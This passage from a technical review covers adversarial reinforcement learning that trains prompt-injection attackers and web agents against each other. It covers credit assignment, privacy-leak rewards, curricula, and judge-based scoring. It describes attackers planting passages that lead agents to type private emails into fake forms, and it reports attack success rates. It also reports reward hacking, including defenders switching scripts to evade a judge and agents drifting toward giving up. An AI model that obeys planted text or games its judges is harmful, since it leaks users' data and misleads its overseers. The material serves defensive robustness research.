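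where "present" marks the items that appear in the model's response. Suppose the booking needs the user's name and email address, while the password and home address should stay private. Giving only the name and email address earns 1. Giving nothing earns 0, and so does giving all four. The model therefore has to choose what to share, and silence is no longer a safe way to score well.

Under the formula, an agent can offset a leak. Giving the name, email address and password earns 0.5, the same as giving the name alone, so leaking the password lowers the total by no more than leaving out the email address does. The penalty for a leak also shrinks as the task lists more private items, and with ten of them, disclosing the password would subtract only 0.1.

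Lan et al. trained on about 700 synthetic examples and report much less inappropriate disclosure with no loss of task performance. The gains carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark that covers leaks in an assistant's actions and tool calls. *It Takes Two* repeated the training on seven models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and got more mixed results. The share of responses that contained what the task needed and nothing private rose for every model, by 0.8 to 29.6 percentage points. Four models included the needed information less often than before. Leaks on PrivacyLens fell for six models and rose slightly for one.

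*It Takes Two* attributes the weak results to the single score, which does not identify the item the model should have left out. Its alternative, SELFCI, uses no reward. The model first writes explanations of why each item should or should not appear. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the explanations for including items and the other given those for withholding them. Training moves the model's choice of each token towards both teachers at once. On the same test, SELFCI gave the best result for each of the seven models, with between 43.8% and 66.3% of responses fully correct. Training with the withholding teacher alone made the model better at protecting private data but worse at including what the task needed.

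Improper disclosure is harder to measure when an assistant handles many tasks. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study of GPT-5 (2025) in which the rate of improper disclosures rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompt five times raised the rate to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different runs. Instructing models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. A verifier that checks only one run of each task would miss many of these leaks.

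*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains privacy preferences into the models in a multi-agent system, and reduces leakage by up to 12.32% with comparable helpfulness. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a small model that advises the agent at each step, and uses failed episodes for reinforcement learning.

An attacker makes these outcomes even harder to judge. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms do not capture an opponent who probes for information to use against the user. SELFCI's evaluation covers only final responses, not reasoning, tool calls or memory, and *It Takes Two* leaves malicious instructions to future work.

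As the flight example shows, a reward that only counts items can miss a leak. The booking needs the email address, so the address belongs to the permitted set. If the agent enters it on the airline's form and also in the fake support ticket, the formula counts one permitted item and no leak. The verifier would have to check whether each item went to a permitted destination, as well as whether the task needs it. CoER's attack verifiers can check the destination because they can check the arguments of a call. But they test only for the disclosure that the attacker was told to obtain, so they would miss the same address sent anywhere else.

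## Assigning credit to single actions from one final score

After a verifier decides how an episode ended, each side gets a single reward, which training must use to adjust the probabilities of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Credit assignment means working out which actions raised or lowered that reward. ARLAS treats all of a side's tokens alike. CoER uses its critics to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Several methods from 2026 estimate how much each turn (one model response and the tool result that follows) contributed to the outcome.

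### One advantage for the whole episode

Wang and colleagues use GRPO to calculate advantages for both the agent and the attacker. Suppose that 16 attempts at the flight booking end in 4 safe bookings, 6 leaks and 6 harmless failures, and that both sides train on these same episodes. The agent's rewards then have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and the attacker's have a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.97. The last column of the table shows the advantages that the same formula gives for CoER's payoffs, although CoER itself uses PPO.

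| How the episode ends | Episodes | Agent, ARLAS payoffs | Attacker, ARLAS payoffs | Agent, CoER payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe task completion | 4 | +1.73 | −0.77 | +1.55 |
| Leak | 6 | −0.58 | +1.29 | −1.03 |
| Harmless failure | 6 | −0.58 | −0.77 | 0 |

Under the ARLAS payoffs, training discourages leaks and harmless failures equally. Under CoER's, it would push the leaks down and leave the failures alone.

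Failures get an advantage of zero in this group because their reward under CoER's payoffs, −0.2, happens to equal the group's average. With 8 leaks and 4 failures instead of 6 of each, the average would drop to −0.3 and a failure would get an advantage of +0.12, so training would encourage the agent to give up. With 8 safe bookings, 4 leaks and 4 failures, a failure would get −0.47. A failure's advantage turns positive when leaks are more than one and a half times as common as safe bookings. Above that ratio, refusing every task would also earn a higher average reward than the agent's current behavior.

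Wang and colleagues average the training loss over all the tokens in the group, so a long episode changes the model more than a short one with the same advantage. They discard episodes whose advantage is zero. With their payoffs, this happens only when all the attempts earn the same reward.

### Four correct steps and a leak

In one of the six leaks, the agent might correctly enter the two cities, set the date, open the results and select the $300 flight. At the fifth step, it types the user's email address into a planted field. All five steps get −0.58, so training makes the agent slightly less likely to enter the right cities next time.

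This error tends to cancel out because other attempts contain the same correct steps. Suppose the agent enters the cities correctly in all 4 successful attempts and in 4 of the 12 others. The average advantage of that step is +0.58, while entering the wrong cities always gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts start correctly, the positive and negative advantages for the first step add up to zero. Typing the address into the planted field occurs only in attempts that leak, so nothing offsets its penalty.

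Over many episodes, the average push on an action $a$ taken in situation $s$ is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

The expected credit for an action is the average final reward after taking it, minus the average final reward across all the actions the agent might take in the same situation. Events at other steps add noise to this credit but don't bias it. In GRPO this is only approximately true, because clipping and division by the standard deviation change how much each episode counts.

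The cancellation can take many attempts. Suppose that setting the date correctly raises the chance of a safe booking from 20% to 30%. With rewards of +1 and −1, this raises the average reward by 0.2, but single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9. The agent would need about 150 attempts with the correct date and another 150 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. An update from a group of 16 attempts will often make the correct step less likely. Training can also reinforce a bad step when the episode ends well. If an agent opens a fake support page, backs out and then books the flight, it gets +1.73 for opening the fake page too.

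The attacker has the same problem. After a leak at the fifth step, all five of its passages get +1.29, although the agent ignored the first four. In Wang and colleagues' game, the agent's input at each step includes the current passage but not the earlier ones, so those could have helped only by changing what the agent did at the time.

Zhang and colleagues accept similar imprecision in training the CoER attacker. Before reinforcement learning, they train it to imitate every passage from successful attacks, including early attempts that did not cause the success. During reinforcement learning, even a passage in the wrong format can share the reward for a later success. Shared credit is easier to justify here than in ARLAS because the CoER attacker receives the agent's response to each attempt and can use the response to a failed passage when writing the next one.

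Longer episodes make credit assignment harder, but nobody has found a general rule for how much. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026; an independent researcher, not the Zhang of CoER) reviews 69 papers published up to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. Zhang later contradicts this, writing that no multiplier based on length alone applies everywhere, because the noise also depends on the baseline, on how the actions are correlated and on which episodes the model tends to produce.

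The later passage is more convincing. The estimate of 100 assumes that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns, which need not hold when the turns are correlated. Even if it did, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 10. Zhang's survey also describes an "echo trap" observed in RAGEN, a training framework for agents. With only a final reward to learn from, agents settled into repeating the same safe actions. The survey reports this as a failure in one study and does not present it as a general rule for long episodes.

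### A critic for each side

Each of CoER's two critics makes a new prediction before every token that its side writes, using only what that side can see. Zhang and colleagues turn these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). If $V(s_j)$ is the prediction before token $j$, and $r_j$ is the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one, the calculation is

$$\delta_j = r_j + \gamma V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j), \qquad A_j = \delta_j + \gamma\lambda A_{j+1}$$

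The quantity $\delta_j$ is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, it is the difference between the actual reward and the final prediction. The advantage $A_j$ adds up this change and all later ones, giving less weight to those further away. CoER sets $\lambda$ to 0.95. It sets the discount $\gamma$ to 1 so that early steps do not lose credit just because the episode is long.

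Suppose the agent's critic predicts 0.1 at the start of the booking and 0.5 after four correct steps. The agent then writes that it must file a support ticket before it can book. If the critic detects the risk of a leak, its prediction drops to about −0.9, and when the leak follows, the reward of −1 is only slightly lower than predicted. Most of the negative advantage therefore goes to the sentence in which the agent accepted the false requirement. The four correct steps can get positive advantages, because the prediction rose while the agent took them.

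The blame also spreads to earlier tokens, but it shrinks by 5% with each one. About half remains after 14 tokens, and about 0.006 ($0.95^{100}$) remains after 100. Since CoER allows the agent up to 8,192 tokens in a single turn, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the early steps of most episodes, and their advantages depend almost entirely on the critic. With $\lambda$ set to 1, every token's advantage would be the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. This relies less on the critic but brings back the noise from everything that happened later.

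A poor critic can cause the wrong actions to be penalized. If it always predicted zero, a final reward of −1 would reach only the last hundred or so tokens the agent wrote. In CoER the agent continues its task after a successful attack, so those tokens might belong to a correct booking made several turns after the leak. For the leaking action to be penalized, the critic's predicted value has to fall when the leak happens.

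The critic also learns slowly about early steps. Its training target at each token is its own prediction plus the advantage, so early in an episode it learns mainly from its own predictions for slightly later tokens. The final reward takes many updates to affect predictions at the start. Zhang and colleagues therefore train only the critics at first, with 100 updates for the agent's critic and 40 for the attacker's, before either policy starts to change. The critics' learning rate is also 20 times that of the policies.

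Each side's calculation covers only the tokens that side wrote. It skips web pages, other tool results and the opponent's text, so a long page between two actions does not weaken the link between them. The critic still reads this material. If the agent opens a page that contains a dangerous passage, the drop in the critic's prediction counts against the last token of the call that opened the page. Over many episodes, these penalties reflect the real risk of opening such pages, but a penalty in any one episode may reflect bad luck.

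### PPO and GRPO trained on the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO by training only the agent, against fixed attack templates. Both runs used the same data and shared settings. The researchers then tested both agents on fixed attacks and against a trained, adaptive attacker that neither agent had trained against.

| Agent | Task success, no attack | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Safe completion, adaptive |
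|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9% | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| PPO | 75.6% | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |

Against fixed attacks, PPO and GRPO had nearly equal safe completion rates, at 67.9% and 68.1%. Against adaptive attacks, PPO led by almost 10 points. GRPO did slightly worse than the untrained model under these attacks because it completed fewer tasks overall and resisted hardly any more attacks. Each GRPO training step also took seven to eight times as long on the same hardware, which Zhang and colleagues give as a practical reason to use PPO when training both sides.

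This is the only direct comparison of the two methods among the four adversarial training systems, and it has several weaknesses. The three random seeds behind each figure changed only the evaluation, so the results show variation between evaluation runs but not between training runs. Zhang and colleagues used the GRPO agent from step 50, where its training reward peaked, and another checkpoint might have given a different result. They also did not compare the methods at equal total compute. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, while CoER's PPO setup makes one. The additional attempts probably explain much of GRPO's extra time per step, but they also mean that each GRPO step uses more episodes.

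The comparison does not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the two methods also differ in their baselines and in how they collect episodes. The near-equal results on fixed attacks suggest that uniform credit was good enough for learning to handle the training attacks. It is still unclear why PPO training carried over better to an adaptive attacker.

### Crediting each turn by its progress

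A success check can provide more than one number if it runs more than once. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train agents on tasks whose success depends on several separate conditions, and test those conditions after every turn. In their example, the user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the alarms named Gym and Work turned off. One attempt reads the list of alarms, changes the time, turns off Gym and declares the task finished, leaving Work on. Another only reads the list and stops. Both attempts earn zero if the only reward is the final one.

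ProCredit first calculates the agent's progress $\Phi_t$, the fraction of conditions that hold after turn $t$. The reward for the turn is half the change in progress:

$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Changing the time and turning off Gym each earn 0.167, and reading the list earns nothing. Undoing an earlier change would earn a negative reward.

ProCredit uses these rewards twice to calculate each turn's advantage. First, it adds their total to the final reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and compares this score with the scores of other attempts, as GRPO does. Second, for each turn, it calculates how much reward the agent earned from that turn to the end and subtracts the average over all turns in the group. The turn's advantage is the sum of the two results. A turn that makes progress therefore gets more credit than the next turn, and the difference is the reward it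 earned.

If the group also contains a fully successful attempt, the three scores are 0, 0.33 and 1.5. The four turns of the attempt that left Work on then get −0.69, −0.69, −0.85 and −1.02. Training still discourages every turn of this failed attempt, but the useful turns less than the premature declaration at the end. Reading the list gets the same credit as changing the time because all of the attempt's progress was still to come at both points.

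Ma and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and averaged three training runs for each method. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% after GRPO and 67.5% after the best method that used only final outcomes. This 4-point lead over the best outcome-only method shrank to 1.2 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points with a 35-billion-parameter one. On harder tasks, some with apps the agent had not seen in training, the leads were 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models gain less because they fail less often, so there is less missing information for the progress measure to recover.

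Their ablations indicate that the timing of credit matters. Adding each attempt's final progress to its score, without crediting particular turns, did not consistently improve on GRPO. Spreading each turn's reward over its tokens lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's result to 63.2%, below GRPO's. So finer credit is not always better, at least when nothing in the environment distinguishes one token from the next.

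Many tasks have no conditions to test along the way. A search agent, for example, may gather evidence for dozens of turns before it gives an answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. They keep a frozen copy of the agent's starting model. After each tool call, the frozen model reads the record so far, and the software calculates the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the known correct answer. The remaining gap $d_k$ is the negative of this number plus a small constant. The credit for the next tool call is

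$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Halving the gap earns a reward of about 0.69 wherever the agent starts, so the same absolute gain earns more when the agent is already close to the answer.

Suppose a search reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.0, a second search leaves it unchanged, opening a document reduces it to 0.5, and a misleading page raises it to 0.7. The four credits are +0.69, 0, +0.69 and −0.34. They add up to 1.05, the same credit as a single move from 2.0 to 0.7, so the agent cannot gain extra credit by adding pointless searches.

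The second search gets no credit in this calculation, even if it produced the link to the useful document. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. This raises the second search to +0.14. The averaging removes the exact protection against padding, which Tao and colleagues accept in order to reward actions whose benefit comes later. Turns near the end also receive a share of the final result. TRACE then adds one-fifth of the turn credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage, so the final outcome still dominates.

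On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model went from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO and 42.6% with TRACE. Averaged over four benchmarks, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 with the larger one. Looking too far ahead hurt performance. With the longest window Tao and colleagues tried, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below plain GRPO. The ablations are single training runs, so small differences between versions may be chance.

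TRACE needs a short answer that the trainers already know. It would not transfer directly to the flight booking, where success is a state of the website that several sequences of clicks could produce.

### Trying a different ending

Progress measures rely on the assumption that a better intermediate position leads to a better result. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, object that an agent can recover from an early mistake, or waste a good position by answering too soon. They stopped search agents just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations from the same point. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher than the success rate of a single attempt. This shows that the same history can end in either success or failure, but not that agents usually recover, because one correct continuation in 32 was enough to count.

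BranPO uses this variation to compare actions. It takes a finished episode, cuts it at a late turn and has the agent continue from there again. If the new ending has the same outcome as the old one, BranPO discards it. For failed episodes and hard tasks, it then moves the cut back one turn and tries again, until it finds an ending with the opposite outcome or uses up its budget. For successful episodes on easy tasks, it normally tries only once.

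In the flight booking example, BranPO could cut the attempt that leaked at the fifth step after its fourth step and have the agent try again from there. Suppose the agent books the flight safely on the second try. The shared first four steps now have one ending worth −1 and one worth +1, so BranPO gives them the average, 0, and compares it with the values for the opening steps of other attempts. In a group of four attempts with one success and three leaks, where only this attempt gained a new ending, the advantage of its first four steps would rise from −0.58 under GRPO to +0.30. The two endings get separate advantages, negative for the leak and positive for the safe booking, so the penalty for the leak no longer reaches the steps before it.

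With a 7-billion-parameter model, BranPO averaged 42.2% exactly correct answers across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the best earlier method. In a second setting with harder training questions, it beat GRPO by about 2.7 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, averaged over two models. Three other methods that sample branches mostly failed to beat GRPO there, so resampling alone does not explain the gain. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, BranPO succeeded in 93.6% of tasks and GRPO in 77.6%. To save computation in such long episodes, Zhao and colleagues divided each one into four segments and cut only at the boundaries between them.

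### Turn-level credit with an attacker present

The experiments in *ProCredit*, *TRACE* and *BranPO* don't include an attacker, so there is no direct evidence that turn-level credit makes agents harder to manipulate. Each method would also need changes to work in adversarial training.

ProCredit looks easiest to adapt, because ARLAS and CoER already detect a successful attack during the episode. This makes the turn of the leak available to the training software, although neither system uses it to assign blame. But Ma and colleagues count only conditions that are false at the start of a task, which excludes "no private data has leaked". A designer would have to add this condition and give it extra weight. If it were one of four equal conditions, the agent would lose 0.125 at the turn when it leaked the data, no more than it would lose for undoing one part of the booking.

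An attacker could distort TRACE's measure, since the frozen model reads the same planted text as the agent. A passage asserting a false answer might lower the probability that model gives the correct one. The tool call that fetched the page would then get negative credit, even if the agent was right to open the page and later ignored the passage. Conversely, a call that leaked a password but returned useful evidence could earn positive turn credit, and only the final reward would reflect the leak.

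BranPO has difficulty here because an ending can change when the attacker writes something different, even if the agent's choice was no better. Reusing the same planted passage after the cut would solve this for one step, but it would not be enough in CoER, where the attacker's later passages depend on what the agent does. The software would have to restore the attacker's history along with the website, and even then the credit for an action would depend on which attacker the agent was facing.

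Zhang's survey treats this dependence as a separate obstacle, which arises whenever one agent's action changes what another agent does next. Seven of the 42 papers the survey examined in full proposed a method to address it. The multi-agent methods the survey describes divide credit among models that work together, such as a coordinator and its specialists, not between opponents.

The survey also proves that a text record can be insufficient to determine whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a hidden condition on a website always determines which of two buttons the agent presses, so the record never includes the other button being pressed under the same condition. The record could then be identical whether the agent's choice helped or hurt. To compare the two actions reliably, the software must restore the same state, including its hidden parts, and try both. GPT-Red's training software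 already does something similar when it discards the attacker's trial runs and returns the agent to a saved point, so the method is at least feasible in adversarial training.

The relative ranking of the methods is also unknown. The papers use different models, tasks and computing budgets, so Zhang does not rank them. Only 10 of the 42 audited papers reported repeated training runs. Most methods have been tested on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, whereas software-engineering agents often take 50 to 100 or more. ARLAS has a limit of five steps, which puts it at the short end of the tested range, where uniform credit should do the least damage.

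No paper in the survey settles whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on many episodes with crude credit assignment or on fewer episodes with precise credit assignment. Zhang guesses that precision becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer. Adversarial training may favor more episodes instead, because each additional episode can also expose the agent to a new attack.

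## Learning when almost every attempt fails

An uninformative group is a set of attempts at one task that all receive the same reward. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so if all 16 attempts at the flight booking receive −1, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

### How often a group teaches nothing

Suppose that one side reaches its goal in a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a task, that the attempts are independent, and that the reward has only two values, as in ARLAS. A group of $G$ attempts is then uninformative with probability

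$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds, and the second those in which every attempt fails. For the groups of 16 in ARLAS and DMAST, the formula gives these figures:

| Success rate | Uninformative groups of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 85% |
| 5% or 95% | 44% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 20% or 80% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.003% |

In each round of training, Wang and colleagues collect a group of 16 episodes on each of 128 tasks. If a side had a 1% chance of winning each episode, about 19 of the 128 groups would include a win it could learn from. With a 5% chance, about 72 would.

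These figures are too high when tasks differ in difficulty. If an attacker wins 5% of the time on every task, 56% of its groups are informative. If it instead always wins on 5% of the tasks and never on the others, its average success rate is the same, but none of its groups are informative. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the probability of an informative group for each task and average the results.

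Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a 1% success rate, increasing the group size from 16 to 64 attempts reduces the share of uninformative groups from 85% to 53%, but each group takes four times as much compute and the number of successes per attempt stays the same. GRPO already gives rare successes a large weight. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, and each failure gets −0.26.

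A critic doesn't remove the shortage of learning signal either. CoER has no groups, but if every attack failed in the same way, the attacker's critic would soon predict that failure from the start of each episode, and the advantages would shrink towards zero.

### When one side wins too often

With the ARLAS payoffs, one side can learn from a set of 16 episodes when the other can't. If some episodes end in a leak and the rest fail without one, the agent gets −1 every time, so it learns nothing, while the attacker learns which passages worked. If the agent books the flight in some episodes and the rest fail without a leak, only the agent learns. If all 16 fail without a leak, neither side learns anything.

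A robust agent therefore leaves the attacker with almost nothing to learn from. The attacker stops improving, and the agent keeps facing attacks it can already resist. On easy tasks, the agent's own groups soon consist almost entirely of successes, so its training stalls too, even if an untried attack would still work. Against a strong attacker or on a hard task, the agent has the opposite problem and almost never earns +1.

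*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the first problem in chat models. The researchers' system, AdvGRPO, trains one model to elicit harmful answers and another to withhold them. When both started without preliminary training, the defender dominated. The researchers' explanation is that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

In the extreme case, the attacker never succeeds. Yin and colleagues used PISmith, a variant of GRPO designed for rare successes, to train a small attacker, Qwen3-4B, directly against two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. After training, the attacker's success rate was 0% against both, even when it had ten attempts at each case and needed only one to work. PISmith keeps the attacker's output more varied while successes are scarce and gives the few successes more weight. On an easier target,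 GPT-5-nano, it had reached 95% on the InjecAgent benchmark, compared with 11% for ordinary GRPO. Such adjustments can make much better use of a few successes, but the attacker must succeed at least once for them to work.

### Imitating successful episodes

One remedy is to first train the models to imitate a stronger model's successes. For ARLAS, Wang and colleagues collected 10,000 episodes in which larger Gemma and Qwen models played both agent and attacker, and kept only those that one side had won. The smaller agent learned to imitate the safe completions, and the smaller attacker the leaks. After this stage both models succeeded some of the time, so reinforcement learning had successes to compare with failures.

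For DMAST, Liu and colleagues collected 4,000 episodes with an attacker and 4,000 without. From the successful ones, they took 4,315 agent steps and 2,963 attacker steps for the models to imitate. About two-thirds of the agent steps came from episodes without an attacker, which they included to keep the agent from becoming too defensive.

Imitation raised the agent's safe completion rate on held-out MiniWob++ tasks from 14.0% to 19.5%. If every task had the average rate, the share of uninformative groups would fall from 9% to 3%. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks were not in the training data, safe completion went from 6.2% to 5.1%, a difference well within the error. Under the same assumption, around 40% of groups there would be uninformative both before and after imitation, so imitation would have done little to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning on those sites.

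In CoER, Zhang and colleagues gave only the attacker a warm-up. Two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attacked the untrained agent, and the attack verifier selected 3,995 successful conversations, containing 11,655 attacker turns, for the attacker to imitate. In later tests against the untrained agent, the attacker's success rate was 38.8% before imitation, 49.6% after it and 65.7% after reinforcement learning.

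An attacker that already succeeds in 38.8% of cases has plenty of successes to learn from. Its warm-up probably mattered more for the range of attacks it could try, one of the purposes Zhang and colleagues give. The agent could also start without imitation, since it already completed 39.6% of tasks safely under adaptive attack.

### Starting against weaker agents

Imitation requires a model that can already win, and there may be no such model when the attacker faces one of the strongest agents. A curriculum avoids this problem by starting the attacker against an agent it can sometimes beat and then moving it to harder ones.

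Yin and colleagues change only the agent under attack between stages, keeping the tasks, reward and training method the same. Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and measure its success rate against each candidate agent on the training tasks. They then choose the most robust agent that the attacker beat at least once. This test takes far less compute than a full round of training that might fail.

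Their results on AgentDyn show how much the sequence matters.

| Agents used in training, in order | Agent tested | Success, one attempt | Success, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

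An attacker that learned to beat GPT-4o-mini could still fail almost every time against Luna. Training against a weak and a strong agent at the same time, as an earlier method called RL-Hammer does, also led to a 0% success rate against both Luna and Terra. The attacker succeeded against the weak agent, but it did not learn enough from those successes to get its first success against the strong one.

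The attacker whose training finished on Terra also worked against six models it had not been trained against. Without further training, it succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases across those models. A developer could therefore use one attacker as the starting point for several agents instead of building a new curriculum for each.

The agents in these experiments stayed fixed. When the attacker and agent train together, the agent gets harder to beat gradually, which gives the attacker a kind of curriculum as long as neither side gets too far ahead. To try to prevent that, AdvGRPO trains the attacker alone before training the two together. When Bullwinkel and colleagues left out this first stage, average attack success against the trained defender rose on all four of their safety benchmarks. On WildJailbreak it rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. The size of the benefit is very uncertain,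 because there were only three runs and the standard deviation without the first stage was 16.9 points.

### Choosing tasks that can be won

Developers can also remove tasks that would produce mostly uninformative groups. Wang and colleagues found that some BrowserGym tasks were impossible because the page's text lacked information the agent needed. For reinforcement learning, they kept only tasks that Gemma 3 27B solved more than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues used a filter that required the agent to succeed in more than 20% of attempts without an attack and the attacker to succeed in more than 10%.

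At a 20% success rate, only 3% of groups would be uninformative, but the DMAST threshold applies to success on clean pages. In an earlier test with Gemma 3 27B, attacks on both the picture and the text cut safe completion from 36.9% to 15.8%. The same proportional drop would take a task from 20% to 8.6%, and 24% of its groups would then be uninformative. The filter removes the tasks with the lowest success rates but leaves some on which the agent will often learn nothing.

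It also leaves the agent without practice at resisting attacks on tasks it cannot do. Real users will ask for such tasks, and an attacker can plant a web form that the agent doesn't know how to use. Adding these tasks back would help only if leaks earned a lower reward than harmless failures, as in CoER. If 8 of 16 attempts leaked and 8 failed harmlessly, CoER's rewards would give the leaks an advantage of −1 and the harmless failures +1. A designer using such rewards should therefore keep some impossible tasks in training, but not so many that the agent learns to give up on tasks it can do.

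Some resistance to leaking carries over from tasks the agent can do. After training on MiniWob++ alone, the DMAST agent leaked in 21.4% of VisualWebArena episodes, down from 41.2%. However, it completed only 10.2% of those tasks safely, about half as often as it leaked.

Removing tasks on which the attacker rarely wins also has a drawback, because the attacker can no longer learn whether it could win them. Its low win rate may mean that the agent is robust on those tasks, or that the attacker has not found the right approach yet.

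### Telling one failure from another

The remedies described so far do not change the terminal reward. Another approach is to give failed attempts different rewards from one another, so that a group can be informative even if every attempt in it fails.

CoER's 0.05 format bonus is the simplest example. A failed attack earns it only if every passage the attacker wrote in that episode was non-empty and in the required format. Extra passages do not increase it. The bonus teaches an attacker to produce usable passages before it has learned to produce effective ones. Once all its passages are usable, every failure earns the same 0.05, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between failures.

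Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, compare each attempt with the best one so far. Their system, AutoInject, trains a small attacker on one pairing of a user task and an attack goal at a time, using GRPO with groups of eight. A separate language model reads the new attempt and the current best, and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. The reward is

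$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{util}} + w\,r_{\text{pref}}$$

where $r_{\text{sec}}$ records whether the attack succeeded, $r_{\text{util}}$ records whether the agent still completed the user's task, and $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the estimated probability. If two attacks fail and the judge gives them 0.6 and 0.3, they receive different rewards, so GRPO can favour the more promising one.

The weight $w$ is 0.8 for the first tenth of the 260 attempts allowed, then falls to 0.5, 0.3 and finally 0.1 for the second half. At first, a failed attack with a high rating from the judge can earn more than a successful one with a low rating. By the end, no failed attack can earn more than a successful one, even if the successful one disrupts the user's task.

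Comparing each attempt with the best one so far helped most where successes were rare. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing this comparison lowered attack success against GPT-5-nano from 36.6% to 25.0%, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against GPT-4.1-nano, which was easier to attack. However, the comparison adds noise because the algorithm can replace the best attempt partway through a group. Two equally good attempts may then get different scores because of the order in which the judge evaluates them.

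AdvGRPO goes further and scores every turn of a conversation. A judge model, GPT-4.1, rates from 0 to 1 how far the defender's latest answer fulfils the attacker's goal. Each turn then becomes a separate training example. The judge also rates the attacker's writing for coherence and for keeping to its goal and assigned strategy. Attackers that reason before writing get a third score for the reasoning. These ratings can differ even when every attack fails.

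Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each kind of score separately within the group before adding them. Otherwise, the score that varies most would drown out the others. Suppose that four attempts receive these scores, with equal weights:

| Attempt | Attack score | Writing score | Advantage if added first | Sum if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.65 | +1.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.58 |
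| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.99 | −1.39 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.55 | +0.92 |

Only the fourth attempt made any progress towards the attack's goal. Adding the scores before normalising them would discourage that attempt, while normalising them before adding encourages it. AdvGRPO then normalises the sums again across the whole batch. If one kind of score is the same throughout a group, it contributes zero and the others still count.

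Separate normalisation also magnifies small differences. If the fourth attempt's attack score were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its normalised value would be almost the same, so a slight inconsistency in the judge could have as much influence as real progress. In the ablation, adding the scores before normalising them raised average attack success against the finished defender on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 30.4%, again with wide variation between runs.

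An attacker can start learning from these rewards. A Qwen3.5-9B attacker with one message per attempt went from 0% to 79.1% success against GPT-4.1 on held-out goals from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. But a harmful answer can be partly complete, so the judge can give partial credit. A check for a leaked password gives only a yes or a no, so an attacker seeking private data would depend more on the ratings of its writing.

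Adding scores also creates more ways to earn reward without doing the intended job. AdvGRPO's attackers often began answering the harmful request themselves, so the software sets the writing score to zero when it detects formatting typical of such answers. It also gives the defender zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because switching scripts could otherwise be an easy way to evade the judge.

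### The potential-based shaping theorem

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which of these rewards are certain to leave the best policy unchanged. It cites an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards its destination but not penalised for riding away, and so learned to ride in small circles near the start.

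Their solution assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

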